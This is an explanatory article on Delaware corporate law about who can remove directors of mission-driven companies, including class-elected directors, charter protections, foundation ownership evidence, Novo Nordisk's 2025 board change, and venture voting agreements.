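# Who can remove directors of mission-driven companies, and whether investors, staff or others can constrain it

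## How company directors are elected and removed

A corporation's board of directors oversees the business and appoints the chief executive. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors. The founders of a mission-driven company want it to pursue some purpose besides profit, so they often give the power to choose and remove directors to a foundation, a trust or another body that does not seek profit. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the company that runs OpenAI's artificial intelligence business, and a trust elects most of the board of Anthropic, another artificial intelligence developer.

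How secure such a power is depends first on the general law of director elections and removals. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's General Corporation Law sets the default rules. Each company also has a charter (formally the certificate of incorporation), its founding document, and bylaws, its more detailed internal rules. The charter ranks above the bylaws, and neither may contradict the statute. Disputes go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which has no juries and hears mostly business cases.

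### Four events that go by the name of "ouster"

Removal, in the strict sense, means ending a director's term before it expires. Stockholders do this by vote and need a majority of all the shares entitled to vote.

Stockholders can also wait for a director's term to end and elect someone else. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provides for an annual election, which the candidate with the most votes wins unless the charter or bylaws set another standard. This makes it much easier to keep a director than to remove one. If a company has 1,000 shares and the holders of 600 attend the annual meeting, an unopposed director keeps the seat with a single vote in favour, even if the other 599 are withheld. Removing the same director mid-term takes 501 votes, because shares absent from the meeting still count towards the total. Directors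 also remain in office after their terms end until stockholders elect successors, so skipping an election leaves the board in place. Any stockholder or director may ask the Court of Chancery to order the meeting once it is 30 days overdue, or 13 months after the last one if the company set no date.

Dismissing a chief executive is different from removing a director. A chief executive is employed as an officer, while a director holds an elected seat, and one person often has both roles. Under section 142 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, officers serve on terms set by the bylaws or the board, and the board normally dismisses them. Stockholders cannot take over that power through a bylaw. The law firm Hodgson Russ explains in *Gorman v. Salamone* that the Court of Chancery struck down such a bylaw in 2015 because it would have interfered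 with the directors' management of the company, although a charter can reserve the power to stockholders. A majority holder who wants a new chief executive therefore usually has to replace directors first and leave the dismissal to the board.

In *Stephen Dalby v. David Kastner*, Vice Chancellor Cook recounts how two investment firms backed Gabb Wireless, a maker of phones for children, and placed designees on its board, who then voted to remove the founder, Stephen Dalby, as chief executive. The board could take away his job, but removing a director would have been up to the stockholders. The claims in *Klaassen v. Allegro*, decided by Vice Chancellor Laster (2013), involved the same distinction. Eldon Klaassen, who held a majority of his company's votes, asked the court to declare that he was still its chief executive. He also claimed to have removed two directors and filled their seats.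 His shares let him vote directly on who sat on the board, but he could influence who was chief executive only through the board.

A board has wide freedom to dismiss officers, but it must deal fairly with its own members when it does so. The law firm Morris James describes a case in which three directors voted to remove two absent directors from their posts as officers. The bylaws allowed dismissal without cause, and the notice of the meeting complied with them, but the court held the dismissals invalid because the notice had misled the absent directors about the meeting's purpose.

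Lastly, a director may resign at any time and for any reason. People with no vote, such as lenders, staff or customers, can press a director to resign, and they do not need the support of a majority to succeed. Two rules in the statute affect how much a resignation achieves. A director may promise in advance to resign if they do not win a set vote at the next election, and may make that promise irrevocable. By default, a director whose resignation takes effect at a later date may still vote on who takes the seat.

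### The Delaware defaults

Section 141(a) places the management of a corporation's business under its board, except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Stockholders control the board mainly by voting on directors. Under Section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote in director elections may remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. The statute does not define cause, but lawyers generally take it to mean serious misconduct or neglect of duty, not a disagreement about strategy.

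Staggered boards are an exception. Their directors are divided into two or three groups, and only one group comes up for election each year. If nine directors are split into three groups, even a stockholder with every vote in the company can win only three seats at the first annual meeting and must wait until the next to reach six. Unless the charter provides otherwise, stockholders can remove these directors before their terms end only for cause. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), a commentary on the Delaware removal cases, explains that boards that fear a takeover like this arrangement because a company can leave thirteen months between annual meetings, and most hostile bidders will not hold an offer open that long.

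The other exception protects minorities under cumulative voting. Section 214 allows a charter to give each stockholder votes equal to their shares multiplied by the number of seats, and to let them cast all those votes for one candidate. On a board with *N* seats, anyone with more than 1/(*N* + 1) of the shares can then be sure of electing one director. With 1,000 shares and seven seats, for example, a holder of 126 shares can cast 882 votes for one candidate, while the holders of the other 874 shares have 6,118 votes, or 874 for each of seven rivals if spread evenly. If stockholders want to remove only part of the board without cause, a director stays if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that director under cumulative voting. This protection does not apply if the majority removes the whole board at once.

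The most important words for mission-driven companies are at the end of section 141(k). A charter may divide the stock into classes and give the holders of one class the right to elect one or more directors, called class directors here. (The statute also uses "classes" for the groups on a staggered board, which are unrelated to classes of stock.) In a vote to remove a class director without cause, only the shares of the class that elected the director count. A body that holds all of a small class can therefore completely control its seats even if others own nearly all the rest of the company.

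The sentence that gives this protection covers only removal without cause. As worded, a class director accused of serious misconduct could therefore face a vote of the stockholders as a whole, including those who had no part in electing that director. A careful drafter would address this in the charter.

Stockholders can remove directors without a meeting. Under section 228, unless the charter forbids it, they can act by signed written consent, without prior notice, if the signers hold enough votes to take the action at a meeting where every share was present. The signed consents must reach the company within 60 days of the first one, and the stockholders who did not sign must be told promptly afterwards. If one holder owns all of a class, that holder's signature is enough. Stockholders use this method regularly. On 15 September 2026, for example, Chancellor McCormick rejected a Xonar Technology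 director's challenge to his removal by written consents, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Section 225* page.

Whoever fills the vacancy left by a removed director may gain more from the removal than the people who carried it out. Under section 223, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, a majority of the directors still in office chooses the replacement, even if too few remain for a quorum. If the seat is elected by a particular class of stockholders, by default the remaining directors elected by that class choose, or the last one does if only one is left. If a company has no directors at all, any officer or stockholder may call a meeting or ask the court to order an election.

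### Why directors cannot remove one another

Only the stockholders, not fellow directors, have the power to remove a director, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. If directors had that power, a bare majority of the board could expel a critic and choose the replacement under section 223. After a few such removals, the stockholders' election would count for little. The Court of Chancery restated the rule in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), where it struck down a proposed bylaw that would have reduced the size of the board.

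A board majority that cannot remove a director can still decline to nominate that director for another term, or end the director's job as an officer. It can also form a committee without the director and delegate much of the board's authority to it, though under section 141(c) the committee of a company formed since July 1996 cannot amend the bylaws or approve most matters that need a stockholder vote. Some boards try to remove the director anyway. Litigation over Gabb continued after Dalby had settled his first suit, and the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Determines Proper Board Membership in the Context of Company Counsel* (2025) describes how the company's lawyers, using company money, joined a faction of the board in trying to force out a director. In August 2025 the court ruled that the attempt had failed.

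That case went to trial less than three months after the complaint. It moved quickly because it was brought under section 225(a), which lets a stockholder, a director, or an officer whose title is disputed ask the Court of Chancery who validly holds an office. The court decides only whether an election, removal or resignation was valid, not whether it was wise.

Section 225(c) also lets the court itself remove a director. The legislature added it in 2009, according to Fox Rothschild's *Challenges to Director Elections, Appointments, Removals or Resignations Under Section 225*. The company, or any stockholder suing on its behalf, may apply. The director must already have either a felony conviction connected with their duties to the company or a court judgment against them for breaching the duty of loyalty, which is the duty to put the company's interests before their own. The court must then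 find that the director did not act in good faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm.

Shocking Technologies asked the court to remove a director without first obtaining the earlier judgment. Morris James reports in *Court Of Chancery Discusses Director Removal Statute* that the court expressed serious concern in 2012 about whether it had the authority to do so, and concludes that such a suit would be very hard to win. Removal under Section 225(c) is slow because someone has to win one case, or a prosecutor has to secure a conviction, before the removal case can begin, and the director keeps voting in the meantime.

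### How far a company may change the defaults

Vaalco Energy had a staggered board until 2010, and its charter and bylaws allowed stockholders to remove directors only for cause. That year it moved to annual elections but kept the for-cause clauses. In late 2015, dissident stockholders announced that they would try to replace some of the directors. The board publicly responded that any such removal would be null and void, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016), and the stockholders sued.

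Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016) sets out the arguments. Vaalco's side pointed out that about 175 public Delaware companies had similar clauses without a staggered board or cumulative voting. Its better argument was that section 141(d) allows a board to have "1, 2 or 3 classes", so a board whose members all stand for election together every year might count as a classified board with a single class, and limiting removal to cause would then be lawful. Vice Chancellor Laster called this a "somewhat oxymoronic concept". According to commentary he relied on from 1974, when the legislature amended the section, the drafters included the number 1 to make clear that a right of one class of stock to elect directors does not create an extra group on a staggered board. Vaalco had also not shown that its board was classified. Laster read out the sentence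 of section 141(k) on removal by majority vote and said that it was the rule.

The ruling covered the charter as well as the bylaws, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2016) stresses. A company with ordinary annual elections cannot use either document to require cause for removing a director. After the decision, plaintiffs' lawyers began sending demand letters to the 175 companies.

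Nutrisystem changed its rules soon after. Its old bylaw required both cause and a two-thirds vote to remove a director. In January 2016 it announced that the board had deleted the cause requirement, but the two-thirds vote stayed, and a stockholder named Harold Frechter challenged it. Vice Chancellor Glasscock (2017) held the bylaw unlawful in *Frechter v. Zier*. Nutrisystem's lawyers had argued that section 141(k) says only that a majority "may" remove directors, so a bylaw could require more. Glasscock thought this reading was unnatural. "May" means that a majority can choose whether to use the power; if a bylaw could take the power away, the reference to a majority would have no effect.

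*Frechter* leaves open whether a company could put the same two-thirds rule in its charter. Glasscock noted that the case involved only a bylaw, and he contrasted the section on bylaws with section 102(b)(4), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, which expressly permits a charter to require a larger vote than the statute does "for any corporate action". There is no equivalent for bylaws. K&L Gates, in *Chancery Court Decision Invalidating Supermajority Director Removal Bylaw Has Broad Implications* (2017), concludes that a higher removal vote must be in the charter to be valid. This is a law firm's reading, not a holding, but it follows the text closely. It also fits with *VAALCO*, because the statute authorizes charter clauses that raise the required vote but not clauses that require cause, unless the board is staggered or the company uses cumulative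 voting.

*Frechter* carries somewhat more authority than Laster's ruling because it is a written opinion. Laster ruled from the bench, and Glasscock called that ruling "instructive" but added that bench rulings are not part of the court's case law. Both decisions read section 141(k) the same way. In practice, a company that wants directors to be hard to remove can stagger the board or write a higher voting threshold for removal into its charter. With a two-thirds requirement, anyone who holds just over a third of the votes can keep a director in place.

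### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders. Delaware treats it as a "nonstock" corporation, which may have members, and its charter or bylaws can define who the members are and what they vote on. Section 141(j) applies the rule on removing directors to nonstock corporations, with members in place of stockholders, unless the charter provides otherwise.

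Where a nonprofit has real members, they can remove directors much as stockholders do. JD Supra describes a family corporation that held a 97-acre property in Virginia. In 2017 a group of relatives signed a written consent that removed all nine directors and elected new ones. Two months later the old board met, rejected its successors and voted to end one sibling's membership. The court upheld the removal and treated the old board's later decisions as invalid, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Determines Proper Board Membership in § 225 Action* (2025).

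At many nonprofits, the sitting directors choose new directors themselves. Under Section 102(a)(4), if neither the charter nor the bylaws say who the members are, the members are the people entitled to vote for the governing body, who on a self-appointing board are the directors. A majority of the directors can therefore remove a colleague with or without cause, which the directors of a business corporation cannot do. Nobody outside the board can vote to reverse the decision.

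Such a nonprofit may hold voting stock in a business. It votes its shares as any other stockholder would, and its directors decide how. Whoever controls the nonprofit's board therefore also controls the seats on the business's board that those shares can elect.

Despite its name, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with stockholders. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, its charter must name one or more public benefits, and its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The directors have considerable room in doing so, because an informed and disinterested decision satisfies their duties unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

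Becoming a public benefit corporation does not change who can remove a company's directors. Under section 361, Delaware's General Corporation Law applies to these companies except where the public benefit subchapter adds or changes a requirement. The subchapter has no rule on removal, so the usual one in section 141(k) applies. Stockholders might lose a lawsuit against directors who favour the public benefit at the expense of profit, but they could still remove all of them the next day without giving a reason. The people the company is meant to benefit have no vote, and the directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. A founder who wants the mission to survive a change of stockholders needs another safeguard, such as a class of stock that elects its own directors.

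### A board with seven seats

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares with one vote each. Its charter fixes the board at seven directors, four elected by Class A and three by Class B. A trust holds all 100 Class A shares, and three funds hold the 900 Class B shares in blocks of 400, 300 and 200. Each director has one vote and a one-year term. There is no cumulative voting, and the stockholders have no contract about how they vote.

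| Seat | Removal without cause | Removal for cause, on the statute's wording | Who fills the vacancy by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the trust's four | The trust alone | Holders of 501 of all 1,000 shares | The remaining trust-elected directors |
| One of the investors' three | Holders of 451 of the 900 Class B shares | Holders of 501 of all 1,000 shares | The remaining investor-elected directors |

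If the trust loses confidence in one of the directors it elected, it can remove that director by delivering a signed consent to the company. The funds, which own 90 per cent of the shares, have no say in the removal. By default, the three remaining trust-elected directors choose the successor, so a trust that wants to make that choice itself would benefit from a charter that reserves the power to it.

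Removing all four at once is riskier. No trust-elected director then remains to fill the seats, so the trust has to elect replacements itself. Until it does, the board has only the three investor-elected directors. They cannot hold a valid meeting under the default quorum, which is a majority of the total number of directors, here four. But bylaws may lower the quorum to as little as a third, which on this board means three, and the investors' directors could then run the company until the trust acted.

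The funds alone elect and remove their own three directors. The largest fund has 400 shares and needs the support of one other fund to reach 451. The funds cannot remove the trust's directors without cause in mid-term or vote them out at the annual election, because they have no vote on those seats.

The position may be reversed when a director is removed for cause. If the general rule applies, the funds have far more than the 501 votes they need to remove a trust-elected director. The trust could not remove an investor-elected director even with the largest fund's support, because together they have exactly 500 votes. But the three remaining trust-elected directors would fill any vacancy the funds created, so the trust would still have four seats. The charter could also require a Class A vote to remove a director for cause, which section 102(b)(4) appears to permit.

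The four trust-elected directors cannot expel any of the other three. They can dismiss the chief executive by four votes to three, but a chief executive who holds one of the investors' seats would remain a director. A court could remove any of the seven under section 225(c) once there has been a conviction or a judgment of disloyalty.

If the founders had staggered the board to make it more stable, they would have weakened the trust. By default, even the trust could then have removed its own directors only for cause, unless a clause in the charter restored its power to remove them freely.

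## The view that a company's charter can settle who removes directors

In the seven-seat company, funds with 90 per cent of the shares could not replace the trust's four directors. Founders who choose this design want that result because they believe that a mission lasts only if the people who would profit from abandoning it cannot replace the board, and that a well-drafted charter can stop them from doing so.

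### The argument from commitment

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, defend a design they helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they write as advocates. They report that the company's founders thought artificial intelligence might soon become immensely powerful, while its developers did not yet face the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies. The founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially. They wanted a legal structure "that could commit the company to safety and responsibility" and still let it earn profits for investors.

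Anthropic first became a public benefit corporation, which still lets stockholders replace the directors. The lawyers therefore added a trust that would eventually elect most of the board. They also designed the trust's powers to become harder for stockholders to override over time, citing the "increasing need for commitment as the company's technology grows more powerful".

The same reasoning applies to other companies. Early investors in a small company give up little when they accept its mission. If the company succeeds, the mission may keep them from making a great deal of money, and a promise they can cancel by majority vote is then least likely to hold. Directors who expect to lose their seats may give way before any vote. On this view, people with no financial stake should get the power to remove directors, and get it early, while investors can still decline to invest or pay less for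 their shares.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, offer a more general version of the argument, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on commitment. A company may do better if it cannot go back on its word. Employees, for example, are more likely to be loyal if they trust the company to keep them on even when layoffs would raise profits. An owner who might sell next month cannot make that promise convincingly, but a foundation can, because it has no owners of its own to demand dividends and the founder who donated the company cannot take it back. Thomsen and colleagues regard shareholder agreements, stock with extra votes and family councils as less binding ways to make such commitments.

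### Building the power into the stock

Suppose the founders of the seven-seat company want to make the trust's power as durable as Delaware law permits. They start with the trust's Class A shares, which need not be worth much. At Anthropic, according to Morley and colleagues, the equivalent stock carries only a very small financial claim. The trust can elect its four directors only because the charter gives Class A shares that right, and a company can amend its charter.

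Section 242 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* makes an amendment difficult. The board must first adopt a resolution that proposes the amendment and declares it advisable, and the holders of a majority of all the voting stock must then approve it. If the amendment would adversely change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of a class, section 242(b)(2) also requires a majority of that class, even if the charter gives the class no such vote. The funds have the required 501 of the company's 1,000 shares, but they would also need four board votes, one more than the three directors they elect, and 51 of the trust's 100 shares.

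In an opinion by Chief Justice Seitz (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court limited the class vote to rights set out in the charter itself. Fox and Snap had amended their charters to protect their officers from some damages claims. Holders of non-voting stock argued that they should have had a separate vote because the amendments took away a power to sue. The court disagreed because the charters did not list that power among the rights of the class, according to Justia's *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*. A trust whose right to receive information, for example, appears only in a side agreement would therefore have to enforce it as a contract.

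Courts also give more weight to the wording of a class's rights than to its rank relative to other stock. LexPlug's *Hartford Accident & Indemnity Co. v. W. S. Dickey Clay Manufacturing Co* summarises a 1942 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that enlarging a higher-ranking class of stock does not, by itself, entitle the class below it to a separate vote.

A charter may also remove part of the protection. Section 242(b)(2) allows a clause under which a majority of all the stock can change the number of authorised shares in a class without that class's approval. If the seven-seat company had such a clause for Class A, the funds could supply the votes to authorise more Class A shares. If the company then sold 101 of them to one of the funds, that fund would outvote the trust within Class A by 101 to 100 and could take all four seats. The board would have to propose the amendment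 and approve the sale, so the danger is greatest when the trust does not yet elect a majority of the directors. Founders can avoid it by leaving the clause out for the special class.

Mergers are a separate risk because other sections of the statute govern them, and a merger can replace a company's charter without the class vote that section 242(b)(2) would require for an amendment. The board must still approve the merger, but careful drafters also give the special class a consent right over any change to its rights, whether by amendment, merger or other means.

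Investors might also try to acquire the Class A shares. Section 202 lets a company restrict transfers of its stock if the share certificate conspicuously notes the restriction or the buyer knows of it. The charter could permit transfers only to a successor trustee, or cancel a Class A share's special vote once anyone else acquires it. Either provision would keep a buyer from getting the special vote, but the people who run the trust can change without any transfer of shares. The rules for choosing trustees therefore matter as much as the stock rules, and they are usually in another document. If the holder is a Delaware nonprofit corporation, a majority of its governing body can by default amend the nonprofit's own charter under section 242(b)(3), although charity law may limit what it can do with its assets.

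Another way around the trust is to add seats to the board and leave Class A alone. By default the bylaws set the number of directors, and stockholders can amend the bylaws without the board's agreement. If the seven-seat company had left the number to its bylaws, the funds could raise it to eleven. If all stockholders together then elected the four new directors, the trust would still elect the four its stock entitled it to, but the other seven would outnumber them.

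Fixing the number of directors in the charter blocks that move, because a change then needs a resolution from the existing board. Defining the trust's right as the election of a majority of the directors, whatever their number, is safer still, as is giving Class A a consent right over the size of the board. Without such a clause, the trust might get no class vote on an enlargement, because the wording of its right would stay the same and the 1942 decision suggests that a court might find no adverse change to the class. A high voting threshold also helps. If the charter required a 95 per cent vote to enlarge the board, section 242(b)(4) would require the same vote to repeal that clause, and the funds have only 90 per cent. None of these provisions helps a trust that leaves its own seats empty. If it filled only two of its four seats, the investors' three directors would outvote its two.

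In a common form of steward-owned company, the people who run the business or work in it, called stewards, hold nearly all the votes but cannot take the profits or sell their votes for gain. An outside foundation holds a veto share, often with about 1 per cent of the votes. The stewards need the foundation's consent to sell the company or change these ownership rules. A Delaware company could create a similar consent right in its charter by attaching it to a class with one share.

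A veto share prevents investors from buying the company outright and the stewards from cashing in. Its holder needs little money or staff, because it has to act only when someone proposes one of the listed changes. But this kind of veto share does not let its holder elect or remove anyone. If the stewards lose interest in the mission without proposing a formal change, the foundation cannot use its veto. The holder of director-electing stock can replace the board in that situation, but it has to understand the business well enough to choose a better one.

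All these clauses protect the holder of the special stock, not the mission. Trustees who no longer want their power can vote to give it up, and the amendment will be valid.

### Companies owned by foundations

Most of the statistical evidence on this kind of control comes from Denmark, where foundations own many of the largest companies. Thomsen and colleagues used an official register of industrial foundations, which are nonprofits whose main goal is to preserve a business. They identified 394 non-financial companies with such owners in 2003, each with assets of at least 1 million kroner, and had data on them up to 2012. They compared these with about 50,000 other companies that met the same asset minimum. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, compared with 38 for companies in general, so they also made separate comparisons with large companies and with family firms.

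Foundation-owned companies had a 30 per cent chance of surviving beyond 40 years, against 10 per cent for the others. Part of this gap arises because founders typically hand companies to foundations some 30 years after starting them, so companies that failed young could not join the foundation-owned group. But among companies that reached 30, 80 per cent of the ordinary ones had disappeared by 60, through closure or merger, compared with only 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones. These numbers need some caution, because the published paper's 30 per cent survival at 40 is hard to reconcile with Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. That summary of working papers from the wider research project reports that 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies reach 50.

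However, Thomsen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between foundation-owned and family firms in the yearly likelihood of closure or merger. Having a committed owner of any kind may therefore matter more than whether that owner is a foundation.

In the raw data, foundation-owned companies lost more managers each year than other companies did, an average of 0.13 against 0.07, but they also had more managers. After Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for the number of managers, company size, profits and industry, foundation-owned companies lost 0.07 fewer a year than other companies. The difference from family firms was 0.03, at the edge of statistical significance. The data do not distinguish managers who resigned from those the board dismissed.

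The evidence on directors comes from *The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014), a working paper on Danish companies with at least 20 employees between 2003 and 2011. By 2011, half of the directors of foundation-owned companies had served for at least twelve years, against 41 per cent of directors of other companies. Børsting and colleagues conclude that turnover is lower under foundation ownership, but their raw averages show little difference. Dividing the number of directors who left each year by the number on the board gives about 11 per cent for foundation-owned companies and 10 per cent for the rest. Several foundations that own companies, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Carlsberg Foundation, helped to fund the project.

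The data show that companies can survive for decades under a foundation that outside investors cannot replace as owner, contrary to critics who think such companies must fail. They do not prove that giving a company to a foundation makes it last or perform better. Thomsen and colleagues think it very likely that founders choose foundation ownership for companies that already suit it, so a long-term outlook may be a cause of foundation ownership rather than a result of it.

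The Danish experience may not carry over to a trust with director-electing stock, either. An industrial foundation usually has much of its wealth in the company, which gives it a financial reason to watch the company closely, while a trust may hold stock with almost no value. Thomsen and colleagues add that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own cash flow. An AI developer that raises billions from outside investors is in a different position.

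A company can also survive without keeping its mission. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study that comes closer to measuring whether companies keep theirs. Across 28 countries, foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings. The same selection problem arises here, since founders who care about these issues are probably more likely to set up a foundation.

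### Novo Nordisk in 2025

The averages are little guide to what happens when a foundation and a board disagree. The best recent example is Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls 77 per cent of the votes through its investment company, Novo Holdings, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). It can do so with only a little over a quarter of the share capital because the company has two classes of shares with unequal votes.

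In 2025 the American company Eli Lilly was taking market share from Novo Nordisk in weight-loss drugs, and by 10 November Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen 51 per cent since the start of the year. Its board and the Foundation both wanted new directors but could not agree on how many existing directors should go. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that the board had proposed adding selected skills while keeping some continuity, and that the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Taking into account that the Foundation controlled most of the votes, the board called a special meeting to elect new members. The chair, Helge Lund, the vice chair and five other independent directors decided not to stand.

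On the same day, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed replacing Lund with its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. At the meeting on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement, the seven directors stepped down and stockholders elected Sørensen and three others (Novo Nordisk, 2025). One non-independent director and the four employee-elected directors kept their seats. No removal vote was needed, because the outgoing directors knew who would win it.

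Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder with 1.79 per cent, announced that it would abstain on every nominee. The California State Teachers' Retirement System planned to vote against the changes, according to Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025). The investors other than the Foundation had only 23 per cent of the votes between them, so they could not have outvoted it.

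The Norwegian fund abstained again when Sørensen stood for re-election in March 2026. It had given no reason in November but now cited concerns about shareholder protection, according to Chopping (2026), in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*. Shareholders re-elected Sørensen, who plans to stay for two to three years.

A foundation with enough votes can therefore replace most of a large listed company's board in less than a month, even when prominent investors object. But the dispute was largely commercial. Lund's board and the Foundation disagreed about how fast the company should change after losing ground to a competitor, and Sørensen said his first task was to help management regain its competitive lead. He also promised to look after the interests of all shareholders. The episode does not show whether the Foundation would act as firmly against a board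 that was making large profits at the expense of the company's purpose.

### The problem of poor stewards

A charter that stops investors from replacing directors protects bad directors as well as good ones. Critics of foundation ownership point out that takeovers do not discipline foundation-owned companies, according to a summary of the debate in Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*. Managers of an ordinary company that performs badly have to worry that someone will buy it cheaply and dismiss them. If a trust elects most of the board, a buyer cannot dismiss the managers without the trust's help.

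Børsting and colleagues describe a choice between the risk that impatient owners dismiss a good manager too early and the risk that patient owners keep a bad one too long. They raise the possibility that closer monitoring by large owners and independent directors is a better cure for short-term thinking than shielding managers from stockholders.

Defenders of these designs can reply that any commitment has this drawback. It is hard to write a charter that separates investors who want to rescue a badly run company from investors who want to drop its mission. Both groups will claim that the board has failed, and either may have the support of investors holding most of the capital. A clause that lets the first group remove directors will therefore also let the second do so. Founders have to decide in advance whether it would be worse to block a rescue or to let investors abandon the mission.

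The Danish research supports part of this reply, in that foundations do not seem to tolerate failure indefinitely. Thomsen and colleagues found that after a year of losses, manager departures rose more in foundation-owned companies than in others, by enough to cancel the usual difference between the two groups. The effect was stronger in comparison with family firms, perhaps because managers who own a company are reluctant to dismiss themselves or their relatives. It was not statistically significant among large companies. Børsting and colleagues, with a somewhat different sample, found that foundation-owned companies were more likely to replace directors, but not executives, after losses.

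But these findings, like the events at Novo Nordisk, concern people whom a foundation can replace. The objection is stronger for the foundation's own board. If the existing members choose their successors, as the trustees of Anthropic's trust do, a group with poor judgement can continue for a long time. Short terms help only a little, because members' colleagues decide whether to reappoint them. Neither Danish study measured how often foundations replace their own board members, so there is no comparable evidence that foundations correct mistakes on their own boards.

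The reply also becomes weaker as the stakes rise. If a trust controls a company whose technology could do great harm, the founders have a stronger reason to keep investors from overruling it. But they also have more to fear from careless or mistaken trustees, since nobody else could then replace the board. Morley and colleagues designed their trust so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. They describe this as "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against what the trustees might do.

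## The view that investors should keep a way to override

When trustees who elect directors make a mistake, the stockholders bear the losses, while the trustees may have no money in the company. People who favour an override think those who bear the losses should have some remedy against the trustees, even one that is hard to use.

The guardians may sincerely misjudge what the mission requires. They may also grow too close to the executives they are meant to oversee. Anthropic chose the first members of its trust, according to Morley and colleagues, and the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about later appointments. Or the guardians may be idle and leave their board seats empty.

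Morley and colleagues accept part of this argument, as their failsafe for stockholders shows. AI Lab Watch, a blog about the safety practices of AI developers, suspects that Anthropic's trust is too weak and objects to the secrecy around the arrangement. But it concedes that other groups should perhaps have power over the trust, for instance "to intervene if the Trust collapses or does something illegitimate".

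Another argument is that companies can raise capital more cheaply if investors keep an override. Suppose investors expect a company to be worth $1 billion under a good board and $400 million under a bad one, and they put the chance of a bad board at one in five. On average they expect $880 million. If they could replace a bad board in time to bring the value back to $800 million, they would expect $960 million. An investor who puts in $100 million would then accept about 10.4 per cent of the company instead of 11.4 per cent. Founders who rule out an override therefore have to give up a larger share, though they may think the commitment is worth it.

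It is harder to say how much less investors actually pay for shares when they have little control over the company. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, describes an insurance company whose founders and early owners had a contract that let them choose the nominees for most board seats as long as they kept 10 per cent of the shares. In September 2022 the company made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer. The share price fell by more than 21 per cent in a day, wiping out over $243 million in market value, and a stockholder sued. The fall is at most suggestive, because it may reflect doubts about this one appointment rather than about founder control in general. Laster also took the facts from the complaint and the settlement papers, because there had been no trial.

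### Contracts among stockholders

Venture capital investors negotiate specific rights before they invest, and seldom ask for a general power to override a board. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an American trade body, publishes standard forms for these deals, which its *Model Legal Documents* calls "industry-embraced". The investors usually buy preferred stock, which is paid before the founders' and employees' common stock when the company is sold. Control of the board depends mostly on the charter, which gives each class of stock its votes, and a voting agreement, in which the stockholders promise one another how they will vote. Section 218(c) of Delaware's General Corporation Law permits such agreements if they are in writing and signed by the parties.

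NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2025) reserves a board seat for a named investor's designee for as long as the investor keeps a minimum shareholding. Everyone who signs must vote for the designee, and must vote to remove them promptly if the investor asks in writing. Signatories may not otherwise vote for removal, though an optional phrase allows it for cause. Founders can get a seat on similar terms. A drafting note advises care with any named director who could "continue to serve at such person's pleasure", so the worry about directors nobody can replace applies to founders as well as trustees.

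The model gives another seat to whoever is chief executive. If the chief executive loses the job but stays on the board, the stockholders must vote that person out and elect the successor. Directors cannot normally remove a colleague, but under this clause a board majority can trigger a removal by dismissing the chief executive. The model also provides for an independent director whom all the other directors choose together, and its sample wording lets a majority of them call for that director's removal. In both cases the stockholders still cast the votes the law requires, but they have promised in advance how they will vote.

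Each party signs a proxy, which authorises others to vote its shares if it breaks the promise. The proxyholders are typically the company's president, the chair of the board and someone the preferred stockholders choose. They may vote the shares if the party fails to vote within five business days of the company's request, or tries to vote against the agreement. The party cannot revoke the proxy while the agreement lasts. The parties can also ask a court for an injunction, and they promise to cooperate in getting a quick hearing.

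The proxy is weaker than it looks. According to NVCA, some lawyers doubt that anyone would use it while the parties disagree about what the agreement requires, because a proxyholder who misread it would be at risk. A fight over a board seat is likely to involve such a disagreement, so the investor may still have to wait for the court.

Consent rights let investors stop an action without electing or removing anyone. NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*, the model charter, requires the approval of a set share of the preferred stock before the company merges, amends its charter or bylaws, or issues stock of equal or higher rank. Since the bylaws usually set the number of directors, a consent right over bylaw amendments can protect a board seat from dilution. NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2020) reminds drafters to check for charter terms that restrict changes in board size.

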